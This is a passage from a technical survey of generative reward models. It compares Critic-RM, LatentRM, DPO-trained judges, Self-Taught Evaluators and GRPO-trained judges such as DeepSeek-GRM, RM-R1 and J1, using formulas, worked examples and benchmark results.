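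The gains were smaller on two datasets where Critic-RM used only its general prompt about helpfulness. On QA Feedback, which has answers to open-ended questions, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 60.4 with summaries and 60.2 with ranking. On SHP, where votes on Reddit determine the preferred answer, it rose from 65.1 to 67.9 with summaries and 66.2 with ranking. These tests have about 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, so chance alone could move each score by about a point. Accuracy rose more on CrossEval, a set of 1,181 pairs covering English, reasoning, code and tool use, from 70.1 to 73.0 with summaries and 74.7 with ranking, but Critic-RM again used special prompts for the code and reasoning items.

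A test of formatting gives better evidence that the critiques themselves help. In RewardBench's mathematics items, people wrote most of the chosen solutions and GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones. The two mark their final answers differently, so a reward model could pick the right solution from its format without checking the mathematics. Yu and colleagues rewrote the rejected solutions to match the format of the chosen ones. The scalar model's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 80.3 to 76.9, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost only 0.7 and 0.4. Critic-RM seems to have relied less on format, as one would expect if its scores depended more on the content of the solutions.

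### Right scores with unsound critiques

The filter compares only the scores, not the text of the critiques. A pair can pass even if a critique invents a fault in the worse answer, or misses the real fault and lowers the score for something trivial. A pair can also pass by luck, just as a guessed verdict could pass Zhang and colleagues' filter. Averaging ten scores helps only if the individual scores are at least slightly informative.

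Yu and colleagues include critiques of this kind among their examples of Critic-RM's strengths. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the least common multiple of two integers. The rejected function counts upwards from the larger number but has no instruction to stop at a common multiple, so it never returns 12 when given 4 and 6. Critic-RM's critique states that the function calculates the least common multiple, and its only criticism is that the function is inefficient. Critic-RM still gives this function a reward of 0.27, against 0.92 for the one that works. The scalar model ranked the broken function higher, so Critic-RM's scoring was an improvement, but anyone who relied on the critique would have kept a broken program.

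In another example, the preferred answer wrongly defines catastrophic forgetting as the difficulty that models trained on small datasets have with new tasks. The term refers to a model losing what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. Critic-RM's critique calls the answer accurate, and again the ranking matches the label. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a model trained on label-filtered critiques can produce correct scores and unsound critiques.

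Defenders of the method can point to the refinement step, which does use the text of the critiques. When Yu and colleagues removed it, accuracy on RewardBench fell. Accuracy also fell when they kept the weights of the two losses constant, or trained on the reward first and the critiques second. The model trained on the same filtered pairs each time, so something about the critiques, or the way the model learned from them, must have contributed to the result. Yu and colleagues present these ablations as bar charts without printed values, so it is hard to say how much each choice contributed.

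The refinement step still depends on the model's own ability to judge critiques. If the model can't identify why a loop never ends, it won't detect that a critique leaves out the problem. Summarising may even make things worse, since a fault that appears in only one critique in ten could be left out of the summary.

### The pairs that the filter discards

Critic-RM drops a pair whenever the model's average scores disagree with the label. When the label is wrong, this cleans the data, which can be valuable given how often annotators disagree. But sometimes the label is right and the model has misjudged the answers. The model has the most to learn from these pairs, and the filter can't distinguish them from the mislabelled ones. The base model scored 84.0 on RewardBench as a judge. If it ranked the training pairs about as well, the filter would remove roughly one in six, and more if the labels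 were noisy.

Discarding these pairs could also strengthen the model's biases. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in half of 1,000 hypothetical pairs, and a model biased towards length ranks 90% of those pairs correctly but only 60% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. The filter keeps 450 pairs that favour the longer answer and 300 that favour the shorter one. The longer answer is therefore preferred in 60% of the remaining pairs, and a reward head trained on them could learn to favour length, although the original labels favoured neither.

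The ablations give some evidence that filtering doesn't mainly strengthen superficial biases. When Yu and colleagues trained on all the pairs without filtering, accuracy fell, especially on hard chat, which includes pairs designed to mislead a judge by making the worse answer look more impressive. If filtering had mainly strengthened superficial biases, removing it should have improved accuracy there. Critic-RM also beat the scalar model on hard chat, by 2.5 points with summaries and 5.1 with ranking. It may still have biases that these items don't test.

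Data cleaning makes the main comparison harder to interpret. In the first version of their study, Yu and colleagues mention that removing noisy pairs also improved the standard scalar model. They don't say by how much, and the published version omits the sentence. They describe the scalar model that scored 86.4 as having the same preference pairs as Critic-RM, which could mean the original set or the filtered one. If it was the original set, some of the 3.2 and 4.1 points came from better data and didn't require the finished model to write critiques. The ablations on refinement and training order suggest that cleaning doesn't explain the whole gain, but they don't show how much it does explain.

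One way to use the discarded pairs is to tell the model which answer is better before it writes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a study from DeepSeek, calls this hinted sampling. Its 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on its own judgements after a filter removed those that disagreed with the label. Unlike Critic-RM's filter, this one checks each judgement separately. The model averaged 68.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 68.0 without hinted judgements and 66.1 without any sampled judgements. The 2.7-point difference between the highest and lowest scores suggests that label-checked judgements help, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect because the comparison didn't include unfiltered judgements.

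The danger of hints is that a model that knows the winner can make up reasons for it. For this reason, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) chose not to show their critic the label in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. *RationalRewards* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation, keeps the hints but adds a test. A teacher model explains a preference with the label in view. It must then infer the preference from the explanation without seeing the label, and the method discards the explanation if it can't. This check is tied more closely to the text than Critic-RM's scores are. However, an explanation with a false but one-sided complaint could still pass. The method also still needs an oracle, because the explanations come from a teacher.

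### Training the critic without a fixed set of critiques

Critic-RM writes and selects its critiques once, before training begins, so they stay the same as the model's writing changes. Lee and colleagues argue that this creates a mismatch between training and use, because the reward head learns from critiques that the model would no longer write. They also object that summarising and ranking are improvised steps with an unclear connection to the final reward.

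Their alternative, LatentRM, keeps the idea of the critique as a latent variable but does away with the ideal critic. The probability of the label becomes an average over the critiques that the model actually writes. The divergence terms disappear, because there is no unknown distribution to match, and Jensen's inequality leaves a single quantity to maximise:

E[ log P(label | x, c) ], averaged over critiques c that the model currently writes

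Here x contains the prompt and all the answers under comparison, and c is one critique covering all of them. The reward head learns to give the correct label a higher probability given the critique. The critic learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each critique is the log-probability that the reward head gives the correct label. Suppose the model writes three critiques, and the head gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with them. The logarithms are about −0.11, −0.51 and −1.20, with an average of −0.61. Training compares each critique with this average, so it makes the first much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the third less likely. Critic-RM would discard the third critique, whereas LatentRM uses it to learn what to avoid.

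Lee and colleagues also cleaned LatentRM's data in almost the opposite way to Critic-RM, which removes the examples that its model gets wrong. They trained small networks to predict preferences from surface features of the text, then removed the 40% of examples that these networks predicted best. They thought such easy examples teach a reward model to rely on shallow patterns.

With a 4-billion-parameter base model, LatentRM scored 0.712 on held-out examples, compared with 0.673 for a scalar model. Lee and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The test examples had been through the same cleaning, which may have put the scalar model at a disadvantage if it relied on surface patterns. The single objective made little difference by itself, since a version that trained the critic separately, with a reward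 for ranking the answers correctly in its written scores, reached 0.706.

The scalar model scored higher on safety, 0.929 against 0.850. Critic-RM gained most in this category, using a prompt that described what a safe answer should do. LatentRM prompts the model to write its own criteria. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, but this contrast adds to the suspicion that Critic-RM's safety gain came partly from its instructions.

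## Training on a model's right and wrong judgements

Critic-RM discards critiques when the model's scores disagree with the label. A generative reward model can learn from such failures. It ends each critique with a verdict, and the two together form a judgement. When the model judges the same two answers several times, it often picks the right answer in some judgements and the wrong one in others. Since the model wrote all of these judgements about the same two answers, training can make it more likely to produce what distinguishes the correct ones.

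### The DPO loss on judgements

Researchers designed direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a language model on pairs of answers. For a judge, each pair consists of two judgements. Let q be everything the judge reads, meaning the user's prompt and both answers. Let j⁺ be a judgement whose verdict matches the preference label and j⁻ one whose verdict does not. DPO treats j⁺ as chosen and j⁻ as rejected:

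m = [log π(j⁺ | q) − log π_ref(j⁺ | q)] − [log π(j⁻ | q) − log π_ref(j⁻ | q)]

L_DPO = −log σ(β · m)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The first bracket measures how much more probable the chosen judgement has become since then, and the second measures the same for the rejected one. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to make the loss low, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

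Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, publish two judgements that make a good example. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", while answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge praised B for its detail and chose it. A judge trained with DPO pointed out that B names three species when the user wanted two, and chose A. Suppose these judgements form a training pair, with A labelled as better and the following invented log-probabilities:

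| Judgement | Frozen copy | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: B names three species, so A is better | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| Rejected: B gives more detail, so B is better | −55 | −57 | −2 |

Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is −ln σ(0), about 0.69. Afterwards m is 4, so with β at 0.1 the loss is −ln σ(0.4), about 0.51. The loss has fallen even though the rejected judgement is still more probable, because DPO measures change from the frozen copy. A pair's weight in the update is proportional to 1 − σ(βm), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40, so training gradually gives relatively more weight to pairs that the model has not yet separated.

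If both judgements open with the same words, those words contribute equally to the two brackets and cancel out, so training acts on the text after the judgements diverge. But it doesn't separate the decisive sentence in that text from the rest. The judgement in favour of A also includes the complaint that A "lacks depth and detail", and DPO would make that complaint more probable along with the useful remark about the number of species.

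The loss works the same way wherever the judgements come from. In *FairJudge* (2026), a stronger teacher writes the chosen judgement, so that judgement is an oracle critique. Mahan and colleagues and the two other teams discussed next take both judgements from the model being trained.

### The gain over imitating correct judgements

Mahan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method in which a model trains on its own reasoning that reaches the known answer. They split their preference data into three parts, and in each of three rounds the latest model judged a new part and then trained on its judgements. One version imitated only the judgements with correct verdicts, and another used DPO on both correct and incorrect judgements.

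Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained their judge, Con-J, in a single round. The starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, judged each pair of answers eight times, which gave up to four pairs of judgements for DPO. Sometimes all eight judgements favoured the same answer, so there was no right judgement to pair with a wrong one. The researchers therefore also told the model that the better answer was better and asked for a judgement, then told it that the worse answer was better and asked for another.

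In EvalPlanner (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes its critique in two parts. It plans the evaluation from the user's prompt alone, then applies the plan to the two answers. For each prompt, it writes five plans and applies each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. The model learns the format by imitating some correct judgements, then goes through two rounds of DPO. The second round uses new prompts and judgements from the updated model.

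In all three methods, the label only sorts the judgements by verdict. Each study compared training on both kinds with training on the correct ones alone:

| Judge and test | Untrained | Correct judgements only | Correct and incorrect judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, general instructions | 67.8 | 67.4 | 73.6 |
| Mahan and colleagues, reasoning | 68.8 | 80.1 | 90.2 |
| Con-J, creative writing | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.4 |
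| Con-J, mathematics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 85.0 |
| Con-J, code | 61.7 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| EvalPlanner, RewardBench | 84.0 | 86.8 | 90.5 |

The first two rows give accuracy after the final round, based on the majority verdict from 32 judgements. The last row comes from a smaller experiment with 2,500 mathematics prompts. Training that included the incorrect judgements scored 3.7 to 20.8 points higher than imitation, which barely improved on the untrained model in four of the six rows.

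One possible explanation, from Ye, Li and colleagues, is that a model trained to imitate correct judgements can learn their shared wording without learning to check which answer has errors. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" may be correct for one pair of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped may be correct for another. With DPO, the two sentences can appear as the chosen and rejected judgements for the same pair, so copying the shared wording no longer lowers the loss.

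The comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of DPO, because EvalPlanner's DPO training followed an imitation phase and Con-J's used additional judgements written with hints. But without the hinted judgements, Con-J still scored 61.3 on creative writing, 77.4 on mathematics and 68.2 on code, well above imitation on all three.

Repeating the process helped less than adding the contrast. Mahan and colleagues' DPO judge, trained on general instructions, scored 81.3, 81.9 and 82.6 on RewardBench over three rounds. A second round raised Saha and colleagues' EvalPlanner from 92.3 to 93.9, whereas using all the data in one round gave only 92.5. The improved model's new judgements seem to have mattered more than the extra prompts.

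Mahan and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 as an oracle. Their small model scored 70.5 on RewardBench when trained to imitate GPT-4's judgements throughout, and 77.1 when trained to imitate its own. Using GPT-4's judgements for the first round and the model's own for the next two gave 78.3. DPO without an oracle scored higher than all of these, at 82.6. This is good evidence that a small model doesn't need oracle critiques, although they didn't report results for DPO with GPT-4's judgements.

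The results against scalar reward models were more even. Con-J beat a scalar model trained on the same data by 3 points on creative writing and roughly tied with it on mathematics and code. Mahan and colleagues' DPO judge matched their scalar model on held-out general instructions and trailed it on held-out reasoning problems, 90.2% to about 94%. But after training on the reasoning data, the DPO judge got 87.2% of RewardBench's unfamiliar reasoning problems right, while the scalar model did worse than chance on them.

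### Hints and right verdicts with wrong reasons

Hints added 11.1 points to Con-J's score on creative writing and 7.6 on mathematics, but results from Mahan and colleagues suggest they may also hurt performance. They told a model which answer was better, asked it to explain why, and trained a judge to imitate the explanations. This judge scored 90.8 on held-out problems from the reasoning dataset, about as good as DPO, but its score on RewardBench fell from 68.6 to 58.2 over three rounds. They suspect that explanations written by a model that has seen the label differ too much from what the judge would write without it.

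The two findings may be compatible. Con-J's test of hints used held-out data from the same domains as its training data, and Mahan and colleagues' hinted judge also did well on that kind of test. But a version of Con-J trained with hints on 80,000 public preference pairs scored between 79.6 and 91.3 in RewardBench's four categories, so hints don't always produce a bad judge. That version also learned from unhinted judgements and from wrong ones, either of which might have offset any harm from the hints.

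The reasons in a judgement can also become less consistent with its verdict. Ye, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the critiques of five Con-J models trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgements. With more training, the critiques became more accurate but matched their verdicts less often. In one problem, soldiers build a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three, which leaves 475 metres a day for the last two. Con-J's critique described an answer of 700 as "straightforward and accurate", but Con-J then picked the other answer, 475. DPO would treat this as a chosen judgement because the verdict is correct. The researchers suspect that Con-J's verdicts improved faster than its reasons because the labels supervise only the verdicts.

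A version of Con-J that gave verdicts without critiques did about as well as the version with critiques on ordinary test data. The researchers then planted a misleading pattern in the training data, for example by rewriting the correct solutions in plain language and the incorrect ones in formal language, and reversed the pattern in the test. When more than a fifth of the training data had this pattern, the version with critiques did significantly better. Learning to write critiques may therefore make a judge less likely to rely on misleading patterns, even when it adds little accuracy on familiar data.

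### Building the worse answer on purpose

All of this requires knowing which answer in each pair is better. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) got these labels without asking anyone, by creating the worse answer themselves.

Suppose a user asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting for a week. A language model first answers normally. It then changes the request to something similar, such as how to dry basil for the winter, and writes a good answer to that. The second answer may be just as fluent and accurate, but it doesn't tell the user how to keep basil fresh, so it becomes the rejected answer to the original question. Simply asking the model for a bad answer worked less well, scoring 80.7 on RewardBench after one round compared with 83.8 for this method, possibly because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot.

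Wang and colleagues took 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct wrote a pair of answers to each prompt. A judge assessed each pair up to 15 times, and the researchers kept one judgement at random from those with the correct verdict. If no verdict was correct, they dropped the pair. They balanced the kept examples so that the better answer came first as often as second, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on them. The new model judged the pairs for the next round. Each round fine-tuned the original Llama model again, so any improvement passed from one round to the next only through the judgements.

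The training used neither DPO nor the failed judgements. EvalPlanner later applied DPO to pairs built in this way. Imitation alone still worked much better here than it had for Con-J, perhaps because the model was larger. Another possible reason is that a correct verdict is less likely to be a lucky guess when one answer addresses the wrong question.

The overall RewardBench score rose in every round, though the chat and reasoning scores sometimes fell:

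| Round | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |

Training on human labels with the same procedure did no better. With HelpSteer2, a human-labelled preference dataset, the score was 85.6 after one round and levelled off at 87.0.

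About two thirds of the total gain came in the first round, when Mixtral wrote the judgements. The Llama model wrote them in later rounds. The process can also start without Mixtral, but when Llama wrote both the answers and the judgements, the first round reached 81.4 instead of 83.9.

Some of the first gain probably came from practice at judging of any kind. Wang and colleagues also trained for one round on pairs about safety, mathematics or coding, and each set raised the safety score by at least 10 points. Even pairs of right and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with dangerous requests, had this effect.

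### What the constructed pairs leave out

In a constructed pair, the rejected answer's fault is usually that it answers a different question. A judge can find this fault by comparing each answer with the prompt, without checking a date, following a calculation or tracing a program. The category scores fit this account, since hard chat rose by 25.3 points while reasoning ended only 2.5 points higher. The judge trained on human labels reached 87.8 on reasoning after three rounds, compared with 83.9 for the one trained on constructed pairs.

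The large gain on hard chat is partly due to the test data resembling the training data. Many of RewardBench's hard-chat items, like the training pairs, have a rejected answer written for a similar but different instruction. On MT-Bench, where people voted between answers by different chatbots, the judge's agreement with those votes rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% over the five rounds. It improved more on HelpSteer2's validation pairs, from 65.5 to 71.0.

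Results on harder tests are similar. Saha and colleagues tested a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator that scored 90.0 on RewardBench. One test had pairs in which only one answer obeyed every constraint in a detailed prompt, and another, JudgeBench, had difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times. The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 46.8 on the first test and 48.3 on JudgeBench, about the same as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with no training as a judge, which scored 44.4 and 50.3.

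EvalPlanner filled part of the gap with mathematics problems, where a known final answer shows which solution is correct. Training on 2,500 of these gave a score of 93.4 on RewardBench's reasoning items, against 89.3 for as many constructed pairs. The constructed pairs gave a better score on hard chat, 82.9 to 79.8. Even with both kinds of data, the version of EvalPlanner built on Llama-3.1 scored only 50.9 on JudgeBench. The version built on the newer Llama-3.3 did improve, from 48.6 to 56.6.

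The construction can also produce a wrong label. In one training example that Wang and colleagues published, a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers give 35% from the same calculation, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase from 12,000. The two requests were so similar that a good answer to one was a good answer to the other. In the judgement kept for training, the judge nevertheless prefers "percentage difference" as the more specific term, although "increase from 12,000" is arguably clearer. A judge trained on examples like this learns to invent reasons for preferring one answer when there are none.

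The trained judge also favoured whichever answer came second. It scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better answer was always second and 85.5 when it was always first. Repeated rounds of the method may amplify the starting model's biases, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

### Unlabelled pairs and predicted labels

Later work has tried to train reward models on pairs of answers that nobody has labelled or deliberately constructed. *GRAM* (2025) trained a generative reward model on unlabelled data before fine-tuning it on labelled pairs, but did not teach it to explain its preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) added explanations in *GRAM-R²*.

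They first trained a separate model to explain a given preference, using about 40,500 examples with labels and written reasons. This "preference-proving" model then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs, and the reward model learned from those. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. In each round, the reward model judged every pair several times and took the majority verdict as the label, unless its confidence was too low. The preference-proving model explained these labels, and the reward model trained on the result. Like the Self-Taught Evaluator, it learned only from accepted judgements.

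Because a model can justify almost any label with stock phrases, the researchers sampled several explanations and ranked them by a score:

Score = −log π(z | s, l) / log π(z)

Here z is the explanation, s the prompt with its two answers, l the label, and π the proving model. Suppose an explanation that discusses details of the answers has a log-probability of −40 given the pair and label, and −100 without them. Its score is −0.40. A stock explanation might have log-probabilities of −30 and −33, for a score of −0.91. The first ranks higher because it depends more on the answers. But the score doesn't measure truth, so a specific but false complaint could also rank highly.

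RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect small errors and ignore style. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, GRAM-R² averaged 10.1 points more on it than an ordinary scalar model and 6.9 points more than an ordinary generative model. These gains combine the effects of the explanations, the million labelled pairs and the self-training, so they don't show how much the unlabelled pairs contributed.

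GRAM-R² needs far more outside information than the Self-Taught Evaluator, but its unlabelled pairs can contain any fault found in real answers, including the false dates and faulty calculations that constructed pairs mostly lack. Its labels are less reliable, however. A majority vote can remove the model's occasional mistakes, but if the model picks the wrong answer every time, the label will be wrong and the proving model will write a justification for it.

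## The case for rewarding only the verdict

Most of the methods described so far train on a fixed set of judgements, which goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write new judgements throughout training. A simple rule ignores the critique and rewards each judgement whose verdict matches the preference label.

Outcome-only training rewards a model only for reaching the correct verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls this "the mainstream approach" for generative reward models, but argues against it. Supporters expect the reward for correct verdicts to teach the model to write useful critiques as well. If checking a calculation leads the model to the right verdict more often than commenting on style does, rewarding right verdicts should make it check more calculations. Nobody has to define a good critique or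 write one for the model to copy.

### How GRPO learns from verdicts

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, normally needs a second network to estimate the expected reward for each prompt. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt.

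For a judge, the prompt contains a user's question and two answers. The model writes a group of judgements, and each gets a reward r. GRPO then calculates the advantage of each judgement, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight judgements and six have the right verdict. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right judgement has an advantage of 0.5 / 0.87, or about +0.58, and each wrong one has −1.5 / 0.87, or about −1.73. The advantages depend on how many of the eight are right:

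| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each right judgement | Advantage of each wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If only one of the eight verdicts is correct, training strongly reinforces it. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that pair, even if all eight are wrong. LatentRM avoids this problem because its reward is the log-probability of the correct label, which can vary even when all eight judgements favour the right answer.

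GRPO applies the advantage to every token of the judgement. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the judgement. The clip limits how far one batch of judgements can move the model. With ε at 0.2, once the probability of a token in a correct judgement has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, the clip stops that batch from pushing it higher. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

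A judgement with the right verdict may contain both a sound calculation and a false complaint, and GRPO gives both the same advantage, +0.58. It can separate them only by comparing many judgements. Suppose that four of the eight judgements redo a calculation and all reach the right verdict, while the other four discuss tone and only two of them are right. The advantages add up to about +2.3 for the first group and about −2.3 for the second. Training therefore makes the model calculate more and discuss tone less, although nobody labelled either habit as good or bad.

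One limit of the method is that, on average, GRPO neither encourages nor discourages statements unrelated to the verdict. By the same arithmetic, if a false complaint appears in three of the six right judgements and one of the two wrong ones, its advantages add up to 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, or about zero.

### Why supporters prefer labels to a teacher's critiques

The practical reason to reward only the verdict is that developers already have preference labels in bulk, while few datasets include critiques. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the DeepSeek study, points out that any preference dataset can supply this reward. Its reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, used 237,000 examples for reinforcement learning.

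Supporters also want the model to find ways of judging that a teacher wouldn't show it. Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *RM-R1* (2025) that a model trained only to imitate a teacher's judgements can pick up superficial patterns. Their formal argument compares a robust feature, such as whether an answer is correct, with a trivial one, such as its length. Developers usually keep only the successful examples for imitation. If the two features disagree mostly in the unsuccessful examples, the filtered data will contain too few disagreements for the model to learn that the trivial feature is unreliable.

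Suppose, using invented rates, that the two features disagree in 1 in 10,000 filtered examples but in 1 in 100 of all examples. A set of 8,700 filtered examples would have about a 42% chance of containing no disagreements, whereas 64,000 unfiltered examples used for reinforcement learning would contain about 640. These set sizes are roughly those that Chen and colleagues used. The argument also assumes that the preference data contain such disagreements, because if length always agrees with the label, no amount of exploration will teach the model that length is a bad guide.

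A teacher's judgements can also be wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge some of their training pairs, about 25% of its judgements were incorrect, mostly on harder chat questions.

### Labels from tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, developers can label pairs of answers without having anyone compare them. In EvalPlanner's mathematics pairs, a solution that reaches the known result is labeled better than one that doesn't. For code, a developer can have a model put a bug into a working program and label the original as better.

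*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built all its training pairs without human preference labels. It reused EvalPlanner's data, which has 5,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and 17,000 pairs based on real chatbot conversations. In the conversation pairs, the worse answer was written for an altered version of the user's request, as in the Self-Taught Evaluator. The reward can then be an exact check on the verdict even when the original request has no single correct answer.

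Practice on mathematics may also improve judgements on other subjects. Removing one mathematics dataset from DeepSeek-GRM's training lowered its RewardBench score from 86.0 to 83.0. Its reasoning score fell by only 1.3 points, while its hard chat score fell by 7.9. A smaller model's hard chat score fell even more, from 74.3 to 63.4. Perhaps checking mathematics for definite errors teaches a model to discount polished style elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

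Such labels can still be wrong, because a check on the final answer will mark a solution correct even if it got there through two errors that cancel out. A judge that notices both errors and rejects the solution would then lose its reward.

### DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1

The three main studies share the same basic reward but differ in how much help the model gets from a teacher beforehand:

| | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 | J1 |
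|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, or Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with 7 to 32 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Teacher's judgements before reinforcement learning | 186,000 from DeepSeek-V2.5 | 8,700 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for the Instruct models | None |
| Examples for reinforcement learning | 237,000 | 64,000 for the Instruct models | 22,000 |
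| Reward for a right or wrong verdict | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | 1 or 0 |

Reward Reasoning Models, the family that includes the RRM-32B judge, also learn from their verdicts by reinforcement learning.

**DeepSeek-GRM** writes its own principles for each question, such as "correctness of the calculation, 40%", then critiques the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10. It earns a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the highest score. In DeepSeek's earlier tests, principles helped only if they were good. GPT-4o's accuracy on hard chat was 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with its own principles, and 77.8 with only those that had led to correct scores. GRPO trains the principles and critiques together because both are part of the judgement. Removing the principles from the finished method lowered its average across four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

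Reinforcement learning without the teacher's judgements still raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7, almost as high as the 68.8 that the model reached by imitating those judgements. Using both methods gave 69.9. The judgements came from a much larger model, so DeepSeek-GRM's best result depends partly on oracle critiques.

The comparison with a scalar model is unusually fair, because the researchers trained one from the same base model on the same preference data:

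| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced PPE, which combines votes between chatbots with questions that have known answers. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of real-world situation. DeepSeek-GRM lost on both parts of PPE, so its higher average comes from the other two benchmarks. Safety explains much of that lead. DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1 on RMB's harmlessness pairs, compared with 51.0 for the scalar model, but the scalar model led on the helpfulness pairs, 83.0 to 80.5. Unlike Critic-RM's safety prompt, DeepSeek-GRM's general criteria don't mention safety, so its advantage on safety is harder to attribute to the prompt.

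DeepSeek-GRM is weak on checkable questions, apparently because it has trouble solving them. When the researchers gave it the correct answer, its score on that part of PPE rose from 59.8 to 91.6. A critique can be a poor guide if the model writing it can't solve the problem.

Because DeepSeek-GRM's principles vary between samples, summing its scores over several judgements also improved its results. The average rose to 71.0 with 32 judgements, and to 72.8 when a separate scalar model selected which half to count. That model was trained to predict whether a judgement matched the label, so it wasn't an independent check on the critiques.

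RM-R1 first decides whether a question is mainly about chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and explains why they matter. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. The models based on Qwen-2.5-Instruct learned this procedure from two teacher models, Claude and o3. When Claude reached the wrong verdict, Chen and colleagues gave o3 the incorrect judgement and the right answer and had it write a corrected version. The other RM-R1 models also had a teacher. They went straight to reinforcement learning, but they had already learned from 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1.

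The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model, which had 70 billion. RM-R1's lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 to the scalar model's 70.9. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, 95.1 to 90.9, and slightly higher on RMB. The two models also had different base models and training data.

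A more controlled test supports having the model write critiques. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same preference data to output verdicts without reasoning, and it averaged 77.4. The RM-R1 version of that model averaged 81.2, with most of the gain on RMB and RM-Bench. Training the verdict-only model to imitate the teacher's judgements first raised its average only to 77.8, so the teacher's data alone doesn't account for the difference. Accuracy also rose when the researchers increased the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing.

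J1 comes closest to learning from labels alone, since it imitates no judgements before reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues observed the trained model outlining criteria, writing its own reference answer and rechecking the answers it was judging. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.6 on PPE, compared with 65.8 for the Llama model without this training and 67.5 for the best scalar model. The scalar model had only 27 billion parameters, but it had trained on about ten times as many pairs.

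Nearly all of J1's improvement was on questions with checkable answers, where it scored 72.9, compared with 65.7 for the untrained model. On human preferences, it gained only 0.4 points, reaching 66.3, while the scalar model scored 68.3. These results support the idea that outcome-only training teaches a model to check facts and calculations, but they are much weaker evidence that it teaches a model what people like.

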